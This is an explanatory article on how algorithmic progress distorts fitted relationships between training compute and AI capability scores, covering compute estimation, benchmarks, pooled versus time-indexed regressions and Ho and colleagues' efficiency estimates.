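# How algorithmic progress distorts the measured link between training compute and AI capability

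## Training compute, capability scores and algorithmic progress

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. More compute generally produces a more capable model. Researchers and regulators often summarise this relationship by plotting capability against compute for models from several years and drawing a line through the points. But training methods improve over those years, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Because of this reduction, known as algorithmic progress, two models trained with equal compute but released at different times can have very different capability scores.

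Two OpenAI models show roughly how large the effect is. GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, took the same amount of compute to train, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics, GPT-3 scored about 44% when the exam's creators tested it in 2020. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores between 80.4% and 85.3% for the newer model, depending on how long it reasons before answering. A curve that assigns one score to each amount of compute cannot fit both models' results.

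Some laws, including California's SB 53, impose duties on developers whose models exceed a fixed amount of training compute. The level of capability that this threshold corresponds to depends on the shape of the curve relating compute to capability, and how long it stays at that level depends on how fast algorithmic progress shifts the curve.

### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.) A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense transformer, every parameter takes part in processing every token, and a rule of thumb gives the total:

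training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. The model's prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the model takes about four more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) uses the same kind of product for image classifiers, multiplying operations per image by the number of images in the dataset and the number of passes through it.

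The rule needs an adjustment for gpt-oss-20b, a "mixture of experts" model in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The model has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them on any one token, so the formula should use 3.6 billion. OpenAI says only that the training text contained "trillions" of tokens, which is too vague to calculate training compute from.

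Chip time gives another estimate of gpt-oss-20b's training compute. The larger gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the 20b model took almost ten times fewer, so somewhat over 210,000. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Assuming the run achieved 40% of that peak, it used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, very close to GPT-3's total. The estimate would be 2.3 × 10^23 at 30% and 3.8 × 10^23 at 50%. Under the rule of thumb, 3 × 10^23 FLOP implies about 14 trillion training tokens, which is consistent with OpenAI's description.

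That estimate is fairly easy to make because OpenAI published the chip hours and parameter counts. Developers of closed models usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have to work from indirect clues, and their estimates can be well off. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind the company's Claude models, and that most of those released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. This gives only an upper bound, and only for "most" models. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the largest Claude models could still exceed 10^26 FLOP. The compute figure for a closed model on a public chart may therefore be wrong by an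 unknown factor, even before anyone fits a trend to the data.

Anyone reporting a compute figure also needs to specify which stages of training it covers. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training follows and includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training used to be a small part of total compute, but according to Epoch AI, laboratories then scaled it much faster than pretraining, to the point that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less total compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5. Applying the rule of thumb to pretraining tokens alone leaves out post-training compute. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified on social media that the 10^26 bound covers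 both stages.

### Three ways to score a model

Studies of algorithmic progress use three kinds of capability measure, which can give conflicting results for the same pair of models.

Pretraining loss is the most direct measure of capability. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. Many researchers instead quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The perplexity in this example is 10, which is the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats loss and perplexity as equivalent. It also treats prediction as equivalent to compression, since the better a model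 predicts a text, the less space the text takes up when stored with the model's help.

Losses are comparable only when every model is measured on the same text and none of them saw it in training. The loss series that OpenAI published in November 2026 meets the first condition and aims to meet the second. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe the series as covering 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on one held-out dataset from the company's own codebase. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, so it leaves out whatever a model gains at that stage.

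A benchmark, such as MMLU, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its scores are easy to understand, but they distinguish between models only over a limited range of ability. Random guessing on a four-option exam earns 25%, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Near either end, large differences in ability barely change the score. The same gain in percentage points can also represent different amounts of progress. Hernandez and Brown remark that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Benchmarks also saturate quickly. Epoch AI found that most of those on which GPT-3 earned a non-trivial score had saturated before GPT-5 appeared, with OpenAI's o3 scoring 93% on MMLU.

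Scores also depend on the testing procedure. An outside evaluation, *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), measured gpt-oss-20b at 69% on MMLU, more than 11 points below the lowest of OpenAI's own figures. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored only 66%, although it beat gpt-oss-20b in OpenAI's tests. Either result puts gpt-oss-20b far above GPT-3, but an estimate of how much more efficiently OpenAI trained it would differ depending on whether it used 69% or 85%.

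Researchers combine benchmarks into a single index to try to get around saturation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on the same scale, models by capability and benchmarks by difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, much as shared opponents let chess ratings rank players who have never met. The same chart can then include an early model that fails every hard benchmark and a recent one that aces every easy benchmark.

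The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its scale is arbitrary, set by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a model at 150 can't meaningfully be called "15% better" than one at 130. Differences between scores can be compared, and in principle a step from 100 to 110 is as large as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI reports that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a human would need.

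A single capability score cannot describe everything a model does. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicted, and worse on a benchmark involving images. They accept the simplification because the score still predicts most benchmark results fairly well.

Models with similar pretraining loss can have very different capability scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, so a researcher who charted loss would have recorded almost no progress between them. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If those scores are ECI points, the gap is a little wider than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

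### Scaling laws and the shift to the left

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. The best known concerns loss. When researchers train models of many sizes with one recipe, meaning the same algorithms and the same kind of data, the loss falls as a power of compute:

loss ≈ A × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and A and b are constants that researchers estimate from the trained models. Hernandez and Brown cite work from early 2020 in which the relation held for language models over several orders of magnitude. If b is 0.05, ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), about 0.89, whether the developer goes from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP or from 10^24 to 10^25.

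Multiplying compute by a given factor has the same effect at any scale. This is the main reason to plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase covers the same distance. A logarithmic axis also spreads out the smaller models. On a linear axis running up to 10^26 FLOP, every model below 10^24 FLOP would fall in the first hundredth of the chart.

Capability indices also look simple on this axis. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. For models that share a recipe,

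S = a + β × log₁₀(C)

where S is the capability score, β is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in compute, and a depends on the quality of the recipe. A benchmark percentage cannot follow such a line for long, since it has to flatten out before 100%.

Algorithmic progress moves the line. Hernandez and Brown defined it as reductions over time in the compute needed to reach past capabilities, and gave an example from image recognition: matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, took 44 times fewer operations by 2019. On the chart, a better recipe reaches each score with less compute, so the whole line shifts to the left. The factor by which the compute requirement falls is the efficiency gain, G. The line for the new recipe is then

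S = a + β × log₁₀(G × C) = a + β × log₁₀(C) + β × log₁₀(G)

The last term is the newer model's gain at the same compute. A shift to the left by log₁₀(G) is therefore also a shift upward by β × log₁₀(G), and a single new model is not enough to determine which description to use.

The product G × C is the effective compute. If methods have become 3 times more efficient since some reference date, a run of 10^25 FLOP does as well as a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have done with the older methods. With an illustrative β of 10 points, that gain adds 10 × log₁₀(3), or about 4.8 points, to the score with the same training compute. Effective compute is relative to the reference date, so a figure that omits the date has no definite meaning.

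The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading here, because cleaner or better chosen training texts can shift the line as well as better architectures. Epoch AI therefore prefers "software progress" and suspects that most of the improvement may come from data.

The definition also assumes that the old and new lines are parallel. If the newer line is steeper, the efficiency gain grows with compute, and a single value of G is correct at only one scale. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. It can reduce the compute needed to match the larger model's performance, but Epoch AI points out that if the largest existing model used 10^25 FLOP, distillation does not make a new run of 10^25 FLOP any more capable than that model. Multiplying the new run's compute by the efficiency gain would raise its effective compute without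 a matching increase in capability.

GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b are unusually easy to compare because they used equal training compute, so a difference in scale cannot explain the gap in their scores. Converting that gap into an efficiency gain still requires a slope, which is how much scores would have improved with extra compute alone. Epoch AI estimated the slope from OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models and arrived at an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times per year, which compounds to anywhere from about 30 to about 3,000 times over five years.

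Most pairs of models differ in compute as well as date. In Epoch AI's set of 231 language models, the newer models were larger and performed better. Scale and efficiency had risen together for years, so it was hard to tell how much of the improvement came from each.

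## Why a fit across years gives the wrong slope

The line for a single recipe, S = a + β × log₁₀(C), can describe models from many years if the constant a rises with the release date. With natural logarithms, this becomes:

S = k × ln(C) + b(t) + error

As before, S is the capability score and C is training compute. The within-family slope k is the number of points gained each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), so a tenfold increase adds about 2.3 × k points. The term b(t) measures the quality of training methods at date t, and algorithmic progress is the rise in b(t) over time. The error covers everything else that makes a model better or worse than expected from its compute and date.

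In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimate that k is 0.168, using families of Llama models that each share a recipe, and that b rises by 0.297 a year at the frontier. Both figures are uncertain and serve here as a worked example. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so one unit is roughly the gap between them. These units are not ECI points.

A pooled fit leaves out b(t) and estimates one slope for models of all dates. This causes omitted-variable bias, which arises when a variable left out of the fit affects the outcome and is correlated with a variable in it. Training methods meet both conditions, since better methods raise scores and methods improved while compute was growing.

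### The size of the error

Suppose that the frontier advances steadily, with ln(C) rising by g each year and b rising by m each year:

ln(C) = c₀ + g × t

b(t) = b₀ + m × t

The first equation gives t = (ln(C) − c₀) / g. Substituting this into the second, and the result into the equation for S, gives

S = (k + m/g) × ln(C) + constant

The pooled slope is therefore k + m/g. The first term is the effect of compute. The second is the algorithmic progress made while compute grew by a factor of e, which the pooled fit misattributes to compute.

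Ho and colleagues found that frontier scores rose by about 0.55 units a year. In this model the yearly gain is k × g + m, so g must be (0.55 − 0.297) / 0.168, or about 1.50, which means compute grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year. That is realistic, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010.

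The pooled slope is then 0.168 + 0.297/1.50, or about 0.37. A tenfold increase in compute therefore appears to raise capability by 0.84 units, when it actually raises it by 0.39. The table shows such a frontier over three years from an arbitrary starting point.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from compute | Gain from algorithmic progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
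| 1 | 4.5 × 10^24 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10^25 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 2.65 |

All four models lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.37, but that slope is more than twice the true effect of compute. A tight fit is therefore no evidence that a pooled slope is right.

By the same formula, if compute growth slowed to about 2.1 times a year (g = 0.75) while methods kept improving at the same rate, the pooled slope would rise to 0.56. Compute would look more powerful only because algorithms had more time to improve between one scale and the next.

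Real datasets are less tidy, because small models keep appearing alongside large ones. An ordinary least-squares fit then has a slope of

k + r² × m/g

where r is the correlation between release date and ln(C), and g is the average yearly growth in ln(C) across the whole dataset. The bias is largest when compute and date move in lockstep. Ho and colleagues ran a pooled fit on every model with a compute estimate and obtained a slope of 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.24. They warn that this method biases the slope upward. The result is above 0.168 but well below 0.37, and a correlation of about 0.5 between date and compute would explain it if the other figures carried over to the wider dataset. The whole interval lies above 0.168. A confidence interval of this kind measures the noise in the sample and takes no account of a missing variable.

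An inflated slope attributes too much of the improvement to compute, which lowers the estimate of algorithmic progress. With the pooled slope, Ho and colleagues' estimate of the efficiency gain at the capability frontier drops from about 6× a year to 2.7×.

Researchers still use such slopes to measure the effect of compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who ask when AI progress could become self-sustaining, need an estimate of how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. They assume that it responds equally to algorithms and compute, so they use the slope from a regression of ECI scores on log compute across models, which is about 6.5 ECI points for each factor of e. They don't mention a date term. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 ECI points apart, or 0.7 or 0.8 of Ho and colleagues' units, depending on the version of Sonnet. By that conversion, 6.5 points is roughly 0.22 to 0.27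 units, which is close to the pooled estimate. A slope of 0.168 would be only 4 to 5 ECI points.

They calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if one more ECI point raises research effort by 15%, and put the current figure at around 9%. With the lower slope and their other assumptions unchanged, the requirement would be 20% to 25%. AI would still fall short of this point, as they conclude, but by a wider margin.

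### Which models lie above the line

On a chart with a pooled line, some later models lie above the line and others below it. For a model with average methods for its date, the steady-frontier equations give

distance above the pooled line = m × (release date − date when the frontier reached that compute)

A model released after the frontier passed its level of compute benefits from extra algorithmic progress, so it lies above the pooled line. Suppose a developer in year 3 of the table trains a model with the year-2 compute, 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The pooled line predicts a score of 2.10, but the model scores 2.40. Gpt-oss-20b is an extreme case, since it was trained with the same amount of compute as GPT-3 but five years later.

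Scaling up without waiting for better methods has the opposite effect. Suppose a developer in year 2 trains a model with 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times the frontier's compute. The pooled line predicts a score of 2.94, but the model scores 2.49 because it lacks the improvements in method that would have arrived in the year and a half the frontier would normally take to reach that scale. An observer might conclude that returns to compute had fallen, although k has not changed.

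A line fitted only to models from one early year has roughly the true slope k if those models used similar methods. Later models then lie above the line by 0.30 units for each year that has passed, whatever their compute. For example, a line fitted to year 0 predicts a score of 1.76 for the year-3 frontier model, which scores 2.65. A later model may lie less far above the line if its developer used poor methods, and the line itself would be too steep if the laboratories with the most compute in the early year also had the best methods.

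The same models can therefore be above a scaling trend fitted to a single year's models and below one fitted to models from many years. A claim that a new model is above or below trend means little unless its author specifies which models were used to fit the trend.

### Why adding the date only partly helps

The obvious remedy is a time-indexed fit, which adds release date as a second explanatory variable. If b(t) rises steadily, this removes the omitted-variable bias. The estimate of k then depends only on differences in compute that the date does not predict, that is, on whether models with more compute score higher than others released at about the same time.

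The steady frontier in the table has no such differences. Every combination of k and m that satisfies 1.50 × k + m = 0.55 fits all four models perfectly. These include k = 0 and m = 0.55, which would mean that compute has no effect, and k = 0.37 and m = 0, which would mean that methods never improved. The data determine the total yearly gain, but not how much of it came from compute and how much from better methods.

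Statisticians call this problem collinearity. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the limitations of its estimates.

When the correlation is strong but imperfect, a time-indexed fit gives an answer, though an imprecise one. Correlation between date and compute multiplies the variance of the estimated k by

1 / (1 − r²)

This factor is about 5 when r is 0.9 and about 10 when r is 0.95, so a researcher would need about five or ten times as many models to get the same precision as with uncorrelated variables. *Regression with Highly Correlated Predictors* also notes that the coefficients become increasingly sensitive to small changes in the data, and argues in its subtitle that omitting a variable is not the solution. Dropping the date would narrow the error bars on k but bring back the original bias.

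The data determine the total gain better than how that gain splits between the two coefficients, so errors in the coefficients tend to offset each other. They don't offset in the estimated efficiency gain, e^(m/k) per year, because a k that is too low and an m that is too high both raise it.

On the benchmark-based scale, Ho and colleagues' regression with a date term put m at 0.37 and the efficiency gain at around 20 times a year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. Those figures imply a k of about 0.12. With compute growing 4.5 times a year, they give a total gain of about 0.55 units a year, the same as the estimates of 0.168 for k and 0.297 for m. But those estimates imply an efficiency gain of 6 times a year instead of 20.

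### Laboratories, selection and uncertain compute

A time-indexed fit also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at a given date, which Epoch AI calls clearly false. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and used around 5 times less training compute, yet it scored slightly higher, at 2.65 against 2.51. With a k of 0.168, using less compute should have lowered GPT-5's score by about 0.27 units. Other differences must have raised its score by about 0.41 units, as much as algorithmic progress adds at the frontier in about 17 months. Ho and colleagues note that a careless analysis could treat the fivefold reduction in compute as one month's progress and conclude that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, each year.

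The direction of the bias depends on which laboratories use the most compute. If those with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit attributes some of the benefit of their methods to compute, so the slope is too steep and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If laboratories with better methods instead use less compute because they need less, the slope is too shallow and the estimate of progress is too high. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) proves this second result for time-indexed fits under mild conditions. Nobody has established which pattern is stronger in practice.

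Adding the date makes this problem worse. The date term accounts for most of the variation in compute, so the same differences between laboratories have a larger effect on what remains. The bias in k is multiplied by 1/(1 − r²), the factor that also inflates the variance, where r is the correlation between compute and date. If r is 0.9, a bias of 0.01 in a pooled fit would become about 0.05 in a time-indexed fit.

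Many studies use only frontier models, meaning those that set a new record when they came out. Selecting models by their scores has two opposing effects on a pooled slope. Among models released at the same time, one with little compute can set a record only if its methods are unusually good, and this flattens the slope. But record-setting models also follow the general growth in compute more closely than other models do, which raises r and steepens the slope. Which effect is larger depends on the dataset.

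The definition of the frontier also changes the estimated rate of progress. With k held at 0.168, Ho and colleagues found an efficiency gain of about 6 times a year among models that set records for capability, and about 9 times a year among models that set records for b, the quality of their methods. The capability records include models that relied more on large budgets than on the best available methods, and they exclude efficient models that were too small to set a record.

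Random errors in the compute estimates add another bias. They flatten the slope because they spread the points horizontally without changing the scores. Suppose that true compute typically varies by a factor of 10 around its average, and that estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 2 (both as standard deviations on a log scale). A pooled slope would shrink by about 8%. In a time-indexed fit with a correlation of 0.9 between compute and date, k would shrink by about 32%, because the errors are much larger relative to the variation in compute that the date doesn't explain. The date coefficient would then be too large, making algorithmic progress look faster than it was.

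Systematic errors in compute estimates can bias the measured rate of algorithmic progress in either direction. If outsiders overestimate the compute of recent models, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said they had for Claude, a time-indexed fit understates algorithmic progress, because those models reached their scores with less compute than the chart shows. Omitting post-training compute makes recent training runs look smaller than they were, so the fit overstates progress. Cunningham and colleagues say that data on training compute since 2024 is scarce, so these errors are hardest to find in the newest part of the chart.

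### Effective compute and the Solow residual

Another approach keeps a single explanatory variable and adjusts the horizontal axis, replacing training compute with effective compute. With steady algorithmic progress, the new axis is

ln(effective compute) = ln(C) + (m/k) × t

With t counted from the reference date, the equation for S becomes

S = k × ln(effective compute) + constant + error

Models from all years should now scatter around one line with the correct slope. In the worked example, m/k is 1.77, so methods become 5.9 times more efficient each year. Combined with compute growth of 4.5 times per year, this makes effective compute grow by a factor of about 26 each year.

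The adjustment becomes very large over long periods. In their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold between 2014 and 2023. They attributed a factor of around one million to physical compute and about 22,000 to better algorithms. They got the 22,000 figure by extending an estimated yearly rate over nine years, and they caution that they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000 times anywhere in their data.

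An adjusted chart can also look more convincing than it should. Suppose a researcher picks any value of k and assigns each model whatever efficiency gain G makes its score come out right:

ln(G) = (S − b₀) / k − ln(C)

Adding ln(C) to both sides gives ln(G × C) = (S − b₀) / k. Because the scores are now on both axes, every model lies exactly on a line with slope k, whatever it scored and whatever k the researcher picked.

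Published adjustments are less extreme. They normally apply one smooth rate of progress to all models, so some scatter remains, and a lot of scatter would still count against the statistical model. But if researchers chose the rate to fit the same scores, part of the good fit results from that choice. The adjusted chart has the same residuals as the time-indexed regression that supplied the rate, and moving the date from the equation to the axis adds no information. On the steady frontier, an efficiency gain of 1.4 times a year with a k of 0.30 and a gain of 22 times a year with a k of 0.12 both produce a perfectly straight line.

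To avoid this circularity, researchers have to estimate the efficiency gain from other evidence. They can measure it in training experiments that compare old and new methods. They can also fix k and the rate of progress in advance and test them on later models. If frontier compute keeps growing at the same rate, however, the wrong split between compute and algorithmic progress can predict those models just as well, so the test is informative only if compute growth changes or the new models vary in size.

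Economists have a similar problem with productivity. The Solow residual is the part of economic growth that increases in capital and labour do not explain. Economists use it to estimate improvements in technology and organisation, which they call total factor productivity. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress the same way, as the increase in capability that training compute does not explain. In the simplest version, capability equals algorithmic efficiency times training compute, and the researcher calculates efficiency by dividing capability by compute, so the equation holds for every model by definition.

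Both residuals contain everything the analyst failed to measure. In AI, this includes better training data, unrecorded post-training, and errors in the compute estimates.

It is harder for AI researchers than for economists, though, to determine how much of the growth the inputs explain. An economist can usually weight capital and labour by their shares of national income, which reflect how much each contributes to output if markets are competitive. Those weights come from outside the output series being explained. Compute's contribution to a capability score has no comparable market price. Cunningham and colleagues use spending shares to weight the inputs to AI research, such as staff and experiments, but they use the regression slope of 6.5 for the effect of compute on capability. They also warn that dividing capability by compute is misleading if efficiency gains vary with scale.

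### When a pooled line still predicts well

A pooled line can forecast accurately even though its slope misstates compute's effect. As long as compute keeps growing and methods keep improving at their usual rates, each increase in compute comes with the usual amount of algorithmic progress, and the pooled slope includes the effects of both. The forecast fails when only one of the two trends changes. The next table uses the figures from the worked example to show one year's gain under several conditions.

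| What happens during the year | Actual gain | Gain predicted by the pooled line |
|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Compute stays flat | 0.30 | 0 |
| Compute only doubles | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Compute grows tenfold | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Algorithmic progress halves | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Algorithmic progress doubles | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The pooled line predicts too little capability when compute growth slows and too much when it speeds up. A change in the pace of algorithmic progress does not affect its predictions, because compute is its only input.

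The pooled line can reasonably be used to predict how capable frontier models will be when training runs reach 10^27 FLOP, provided nothing disturbs either trend. But estimating what a laboratory would gain from ten times more chips today, or lose under a cap on training compute, requires k, because the pooled line would overstate both effects.

The pace of progress does change. Ho and colleagues extrapolated frontier scores from the data available in September 2024 and found that the line slightly underestimated the following year's scores, probably because of reasoning models, which work at length on a problem before answering. The line plotted scores against time alone, but it relied on the same assumption of steady progress. In a search for a break in the trend, the frontier's estimated pace was 0.35 units a year before the spring of 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. The evidence for a break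 is only moderate, since the same procedure detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that had none.

Compute growth has been less steady too. Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, so any pooled line with a positive slope would have predicted a lower score for it. But GPT-5 came out six months after GPT-4.5 and scored 0.56 units higher, about as much as the frontier normally gains in a year.

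## Regressions that add release date to compute

The simplest forecasts of benchmark scores use scale and ignore release date. For example, *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) used model scale and details of the experimental set-up to predict performance on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives an idea of what a compute-only curve leaves out. It collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted a single S-shaped curve of score against compute to all of them.

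Converting the scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction after a correction for guessing, turns this curve into a straight line. The published coefficients don't include a unit for compute, but they give sensible scores if compute is in units of 10^18 FLOP and the logarithm of compute is natural. With these assumptions, the curve predicts 32% for Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and 95% for GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. A tenfold increase in compute adds 1.01 to the log-odds. In a regression that also includes release period and developer, the same increase adds 0.79. The two fits use different methods, so the gap is only a rough measure of the bias, but it has the expected sign.

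### Putting the date into a scaling law

The best-known time-indexed fit comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. It measures capability by loss instead of benchmark scores, which allowed the researchers to go back to 2012. They gathered over 400 models from about 200 papers, including 25 they evaluated themselves. The test texts were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of English text. For 231 of the models, they had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size that the analysis needed. They used at most three models from any one paper so that a few papers with many similar models would not dominate the result.

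Their starting point was a scaling law for models trained with one recipe, known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited model size and data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

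Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more over time. They replaced N and D with an effective number of parameters and an effective amount of data:

N_eff = N × e^(α′ × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′ × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date in years, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Substituting these into the scaling law gives

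L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

where α_year = α × α′ and β_year = β × β′. The regression estimates α_year and β_year directly, and dividing them by α and β gives the growth rates. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, and the time it takes to double through better methods alone is

doubling time = ln(2) / (α′ + β′)

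The compute needed for a given loss halves in the same time. In the original preprint, α is 0.068 and α_year is 0.004, so α′ is about 0.06. Its β is 0.040 and its β_year is 0.036, so β′ is 0.90. The sum of α′ and β′ is 0.96 a year, which gives a doubling time of 8.7 months. The published median of 8.4 months differs slightly because it comes from refitting the equation to many resampled versions of the dataset.

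Taken at face value, these coefficients mean that data efficiency doubled every nine months, while parameter efficiency would take almost 12 years to double. But neither date coefficient differs significantly from zero on its own. Resampled datasets that gave a high value for one tended to give a low value for the other, and only their combined effect was reasonably stable. Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, later wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data efficiency to parameter efficiency.

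### Choosing among 90 equations

The exponents in the equation above could differ between test texts, for instance, or change over time. Ho and colleagues compared around 90 variants of the equation by leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting each to all the models but one, predicting the loss of the one left out, and repeating this for every model. Their preferred variant lets A and B vary between test texts but uses the same exponents and rates of progress for all three texts. It also sets E to zero, because they could not estimate it well from the data. Its predictions explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out losses.

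This accuracy is weak evidence about the rate of progress, because a model that divided the gains differently between scale and date could predict nearly the same losses. Cross-validation also could not determine what form the progress took. Versions of the model in which the exponents varied, so that better methods changed the slope of the curve instead of shifting it, explained between 88% and 91% of the variance.

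Most changes to the set-up had little effect on the estimated halving time. It was 8.8 months with an irreducible loss added and 8.0 months after allowing for differences in how models split text into tokens. The definition of training data mattered more, because some models pass over their dataset several times. Counting every pass gave a halving time of 3.5 months, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 20.9, but that version dropped about 90 models whose number of passes was unknown. Assuming a single pass for those models brought the estimate back to 9.1 months.

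### Why the published intervals differ

Different versions of the study give different intervals for what looks like the same result. The versions also differ in the equations they include and the confidence level they use.

| Version | Equations included | Median halving time | Interval | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 preprint | Preferred one | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
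| March 2024 preprint | Ten best | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months (95%) | 2.9× (1.6× to 256×) |
| Conference paper | Preferred one | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months (90%) | 3.9× (2.1× to 12×) |
| Conference paper | All those charted | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 months (95%) | 3.0× (1.4× to 133×) |

The "5 to 14 months" in the preprint's abstract and Epoch AI's 2024 blog post comes from rounding the first row. The conference paper's abstract gives about 8 months, with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. Those figures seem to come from the last row, although the body of the paper labels the interval as 95%. A chart in the body also swaps the medians of 6.1 and 7.5 months.

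Ho's 2026 essay gives the result as 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×, and attributes the wider interval to updated data. Those limits are 22 months and 2 months converted into yearly gains. The essay also notes that Parker Whitfill found a bug in the original code, which did not change the numbers much.

The wide interval better reflects what the study established, since nobody knows which equation is right. The conference paper acknowledges that the fast end of this interval is hard to believe. Later work still relies on the narrow interval. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as one of its four estimates of efficiency progress.

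### Dividing the credit between scale and algorithms

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement between particular models came from each cause. In a nonlinear equation, the answer depends on the order in which the causes are added. Suppose that perplexity falls from 50 to 20 between an old model and a new one. Raising compute might remove 24 of those 30 points if it comes before the improvement in methods, but only 18 if it comes after. A Shapley value averages over the possible orders, so it assigns compute 21 points, or 70% of the improvement.

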